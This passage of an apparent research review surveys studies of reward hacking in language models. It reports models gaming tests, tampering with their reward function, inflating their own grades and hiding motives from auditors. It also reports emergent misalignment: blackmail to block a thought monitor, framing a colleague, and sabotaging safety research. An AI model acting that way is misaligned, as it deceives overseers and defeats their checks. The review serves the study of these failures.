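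Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. It was trained to imitate example responses, then went through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases and was neutral on the other five. Afterward, the trained model exploited the other five much more often too. One of these was a supposed bias toward poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself, and none of the example responses contained such a stanza.

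A collection of 47 habits would not explain the model's behavior, because it also acted on biases it had never read about before the test. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model sometimes put a pointless code block in its answer. It acted on reported preferences more often when the article described reward models than when it described other groups, such as mathematicians, so it hadn't simply become more suggestible.

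This behaves like a pointer goal, because what the model does changes with its beliefs about reward models. Most of the effect depended on those beliefs, since the model used the untrained biases much less when the researchers skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training. The goal may have formed as in the example of five tasks that share one reward weight, because all 47 kinds of response strengthen the same consideration, "reward models like this".

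The experiment shows that training can produce such a goal, but not that ordinary training does, since the researchers planted the knowledge and then rewarded its use. Reinforcement learning produced the goal even without the imitation stage, although imitation helped by making the model try biased responses often enough for the reward to reinforce them. Marks and colleagues define an objective by behavior across many settings, so their result doesn't settle whether the model values high scores for their own sake.

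A grader can also shape what a model says about its own goals. This model learned to hide what it was doing. One of the 47 biases was a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in training had influenced a response, and the researchers also trained the model to resist hostile questioning. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all succeeded by finding the planted documents. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed.

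In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of responses and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. This model also exploited held-out biases, but a version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not. This may be because training on pairs emphasizes what makes one response score higher, while imitation copies everything about a response, but they didn't test this.

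They also found a feature, a pattern in the model's activations, that was active whenever the model recommended a movie for no reason, wrote needless decimal places or exploited several other biases. It was active on the planted documents too. This suggests that one representation underlies many of the behaviors. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not edit it to see whether the behavior changed.

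### Documents about how models behave

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues changed beliefs about Claude rather than about graders. One set of training documents described a Claude that is driven to maximize reward and often games its tasks, and the other described a Claude that does what users intend and never games anything. Neither set contained an example of gaming.

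| Model | Measure | Before | After "Claude games tasks" | After "Claude never does" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the series | Gamed the task | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model in the series | Reasoned about getting reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Gamed the task | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reasoned about getting reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In the last column, gaming falls while reasoning about reward rises slightly. Some of the well-behaved Claude's documents included the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, and the models seem to have learned that motive along with the good behavior. Developers would have missed the motive if they had measured only gaming.

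These models had learned what something called Claude is like, and they acted a little more like it. That fits Turner's suggestion that a model may start to pursue reward because it has read that AIs do. But realistic further training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviors, such as deceiving users and overwriting tests, and left only small changes in milder ones.

A belief with hardly any visible effect may still influence what a model learns from a flawed grader. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models the same documents, trained them to be helpful until they showed very little reward-seeking, and then put them in a toy environment that rewarded gaming. All the models gamed more, but the ones that had read about a reward-driven Claude also reasoned about reward much more than the others. Hu and colleagues call all of these results preliminary, and they used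 far more text about this than a model would normally see.

### Letting a model control its own score

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of exploitable tasks, then tested whether they would edit their own reward function. The exploits became more serious with each task, starting with flattery about users' political views. After training on the full series, the model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. A model that hadn't trained on these tasks never did so in 100,000 attempts.

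The editing was new to the model, so it had learned more than the exploits it practiced. But if reward had been its main goal, it should have made such edits far more often than once in 700 attempts, unless it usually failed to notice that it could.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made tampering as easy as possible by letting a model grade itself. The model writes an answer y, then gives it a grade g between 0 and 1, which becomes its reward. An ideal reward maximizer would always claim the top grade of 1. If honest work earns at most r on average, claiming the top grade earns at least 1 − r more at every step. With r = 0.2, the gain is at least 0.8.

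A trained model can arrive at the same behavior without wanting reward. For a self-graded answer, the policy-gradient update is

g · [ ∇ log π(y) + ∇ log π(g | y) ]

The last term makes high grades more likely, because they have a larger multiplier. If the grade doesn't depend on how good the answer is, the term for the answer averages to zero, so nothing pushes the model to write better answers.

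Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on summarizing news, classifying movie reviews and simple arithmetic. When Llama's own grades determined its reward, it soon gave its summaries about 0.95, though their measured accuracy was only about 0.05. With an outside grader, accuracy was about 0.20. In a third version, the model graded itself but the grades didn't affect its reward. Its grades were still too high by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they did affect it.

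More than half of the grade inflation on summaries appeared without any incentive. Part of it may come from the metric, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can underrate a good summary that uses different words. The difference between the versions with and without the incentive is better evidence, because both used the same metric. Still, the experiment doesn't separate a goal from a habit of writing high numbers. To test this, one could freeze the weights, convince the model that low grades now earn reward, and see whether it starts to lower its own grades. Inflating its grades didn't stop Mistral from solving arithmetic problems, where it kept an accuracy of about 0.75.

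### From exploiting tests to wider misbehavior

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models learned the exploits and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to tests, including pretending to share their developers' aims, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many others.

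Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass them only by exploiting them. The prompt hinted at the exploits. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then tested the model in situations without any coding, such as one where it could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system that would monitor its thoughts, and another where it could frame a colleague for a violation so that its own trading program would expand. The cheating models misbehaved more than models trained on a repaired version of the same problems. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

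One explanation for this behavior is that the model already associated cheating with being a bad sort of AI, and training strengthened the whole association. On this account, training changed the model's values without making it want reward. This explanation fits better than a habit of exploiting tests, which wouldn't account for all of the behavior, or a goal of scoring well, which doesn't easily explain framing a colleague when nobody was offering a reward for it.

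Cheating doesn't always spread this way. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, in exploitable coding environments. Its rate of cheating on one set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%, but extreme emergent misalignment stayed near zero. The studies differ in model, environment and amount of cheating, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

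### What a model learns before it cheats

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns as it comes to cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems graded by an incomplete set of tests that it could exploit in three ways. The model saw only the problems, not the tests or their flaws. To check whether its programs worked, they used a complete set of tests that played no part in the training.

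At regular intervals during training, the researchers showed the model the same programs and asked whether each one solved its problem, whether the grader would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. The model became good at answering these questions in that order, at around steps 27, 47 and 103. Frequent cheating began at around step 164. In its reasoning at step 40, the model usually defended a cheating program as a correct solution. By step 200, it usually admitted that the program was wrong but would pass.

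Beigi and colleagues call this combination of skills proxy internalization. It predicted later cheating better than a model's current behavior did. Models that cheated less than 5% of the time but scored high on the questions were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later.

At step 180, when the model was cheating about 40% of the time, the researchers copied it and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the model about the change.

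| Reward from step 180 | Cheating afterward | Cheating programs that the model fully understood |
|---|---|---|
| The same flawed tests | Rises to about 65% | 78% |
| Complete, correct tests | Falls to 3% | 71% |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% | Falls to about 15% |

After the researchers repaired two of the three flaws, the model switched to the remaining one. Its understanding of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more. After 80 steps with the correct tests, the researchers brought back the flawed ones. The model was cheating frequently again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

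Correct rewards therefore changed the model's behavior but left its knowledge of the grader in place. This knowledge doesn't reveal what the model wants, since an honest programmer also benefits from knowing when a program would pass the tests and still be wrong. The quick return to cheating could come from this knowledge or from a suppressed habit. To find out which, the researchers could train a model on correct tests from the start, teach it how the flawed grader works, and measure how long it takes to start cheating.

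Removing these representations from the model's activations lowered cheating by 26 percentage points, which shows that the model uses them. The removal barely affected its ability to code, but it led to more ordinary failures. The skill rose about 45 steps before misbehavior on unrelated questions did, so it may be a warning sign. This timing doesn't show that the skill causes the misbehavior, since many things rise during training.

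### Rewarded answers and the reasoning behind them

Repairing the grader might not be enough, because an update reinforces the reasoning that led to an answer as well as the answer itself. Turner points to an experiment in which researchers trained a model on coding problems and discarded every response that cheated by treating the test cases specially. The trained model nevertheless cheated more than before. In many of the remaining responses, the model had considered cheating before it gave an honest answer, and training had reinforced that thought.

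A desire for reward can't explain this result, since cheating never earned any. Turner takes it as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations come before it. One critic replies that this holds for reasoning the model writes down, but not necessarily for the hidden computation behind it. The update makes the same words more likely by whatever change to the weights is easiest, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced them.

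Khursheed and colleagues saw something similar in models with a trained character. Before any training on bad behavior, they trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a document with five rules for how it should behave. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favor American interests. The training worked, and the model chose the listed cheeses almost every time.

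The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. In 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of these requests harmfully to answering 82%. The models with a constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps and had caught up after 120. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the rule itself didn't cause the delay.

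The models with a constitution still referred to their rules, but in 92% of their harmful answers they first argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because the user wanted "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of cases and often gave no justification. The reward depended only on the answer, so any reasoning that ended in a harmful answer could earn it. For a model that starts by consulting its rules, the easiest way to do this is probably to find a loophole. It can keep citing its values after they no longer have much effect on the behavior that earns reward.

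Some of the character survived outside that behavior. After training in the exploitable coding environments, the models with a constitution cheated on coding tasks, but on short writing tasks that openly stated how to get a good grade, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Those writing tasks should have been the easiest place to get high scores, so the cheating looks more like a habit tied to coding than a general desire for high scores. After Redwood's training, the larger gpt-oss-120b had a broader preference for whatever graders like, so the outcome may depend on the model or the environment. Each constitution also had only one training run.

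### What a student takes from its judge

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked what a model picks up from a grader it can't see. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. A model therefore scores higher on average by answering when the grader is more likely than not to accept its answer.

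A grader's verdict on a single answer had little effect on the model's answers to other questions. If a grader wrongly rewarded an answer, the model learned that answer for that question only. Correct verdicts had little wider effect either, and training with knowledgeable graders improved only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. But when a grader rejected answers to a whole kind of question, the model learned to avoid other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions produced 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, and one strict grader rejected 11 of them. Afterward, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, including ones that never came up in training. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it got 94% of those right.

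To confirm the cause, they fixed all the other verdicts and changed only those 12 by hand.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former capitals Llama then refused | Former capitals Qwen2.5 then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The middle row is odd for a model trying to maximize reward. The training questions included 17 about former capitals, and Llama got five of them wrong. The grader rejected four of the correct answers, so it accepted at least eight of the 17. Giving its original answers would have earned the model an average of at least 0.47, and refusing them all would have earned 0.5. The model refused most of these questions, even though doing so could raise its average reward by at most 0.03. It also refused most of the former capitals that its own judges would have accepted.

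So the model learned a shortcut for one kind of question rather than what its judge thinks, and it kept the knowledge that the shortcut hides. The model in Marks and colleagues' experiment generalized from its rewards very differently, because it already had a concept of reward models that connected chocolate in recipes with code blocks. Without such a concept, a model could generalize only from the questions and its own answers.

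### Inoculation prompting

If learning to cheat leads to other bad behavior because the model associates cheating with misconduct, developers could try to weaken that association. Inoculation prompting does this by stating in the training prompt that the exploits are acceptable. Developers leave that statement out when they deploy the model.

A version of the two-weight policy shows how this might work. One weight stands for passing tests and the other for doing things the model considers wrong, and both start at 0. The model cheats and receives a reward of 1. Without the instruction, both considerations are present, so both weights rise to 0.5. The model then accepts an offer of misconduct unrelated to tests 62% of the time, up from 50%. With the instruction, the model doesn't see the cheating as wrong, so only the weight for passing tests rises, and the chance of other misconduct stays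 at 50%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found this the most reliable remedy they tried. In Jose and Stastny's replication, models with the instruction still learned to cheat but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. One change in the prompt altered what the models learned from the same actions and rewards, which is strong evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine a model's values.

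However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which the method had no measurable benefit. The method can also make models learn exploits faster, and it works only when developers control the training prompt.

To get around that last limit, Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to adopt this view, since it defended the idea in debates and judged its own cheating more favorably. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models, and it did worse on all ten component measures.

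The researchers think the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. Documents were able to create a new link. When the researchers trained a model on texts in which cheating AIs judge actions by their consequences, and then trained it to cheat, it more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. Neither step had much effect without the other. These results all come from one model, and more or better documents might break the existing link.

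The result also matters for experiments that use documents to plant beliefs about graders, including the contrastive method. Even if a model states a belief, defends it and acts on it in familiar tasks, later training may still affect the model as if it believed something else.

### Warnings, hidden graders and separate scores

Developers can also forbid cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this on already trained models in text games with planted opportunities to cheat. All five models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less again when it explicitly banned exploits, but they did not stop completely. A reminder did even less for Khursheed and colleagues' models. When the researchers showed the models the constitution again after the harmful training, their refusals stayed far below the earlier level. Mixing questions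 about the constitution into the coding training and rewarding good answers to them also did not reduce cheating on coding tasks.

Separating a model's opinion of its work from its reward removes the simplest form of tampering. In Africa and Ting's experiment, this ended the extra inflation but not the ordinary overconfidence. They warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it expected people to use them to decide whether to deploy it. Yue and Vance replaced the judge with the model as it was before training. They sampled 32 answers from this untrained model and rewarded the model being trained for matching the most common answer, or for saying "I don't know" when the samples disagreed. On new questions this worked about as well as using an answer key, and the model kept about nine in ten of the former capitals it knew. The model being trained can't influence the samples,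 so it can't raise its reward by changing its opinion of itself.

Hiding the grader seems to offer less protection. Beigi and colleagues' model never saw its tests but still learned to predict and exploit them, because it could infer from the rewards what the tests accepted. Learning this took over 150 steps, while Jose and Stastny's models, which had hints, needed fewer than 24. The models and tasks were too different to say how much of the delay came from the missing hints. A model can also learn about graders long before one grades it, as the model with the 52 biases did. To keep a grader secret, developers would have to keep descriptions of it out of the training text as well as the prompt.
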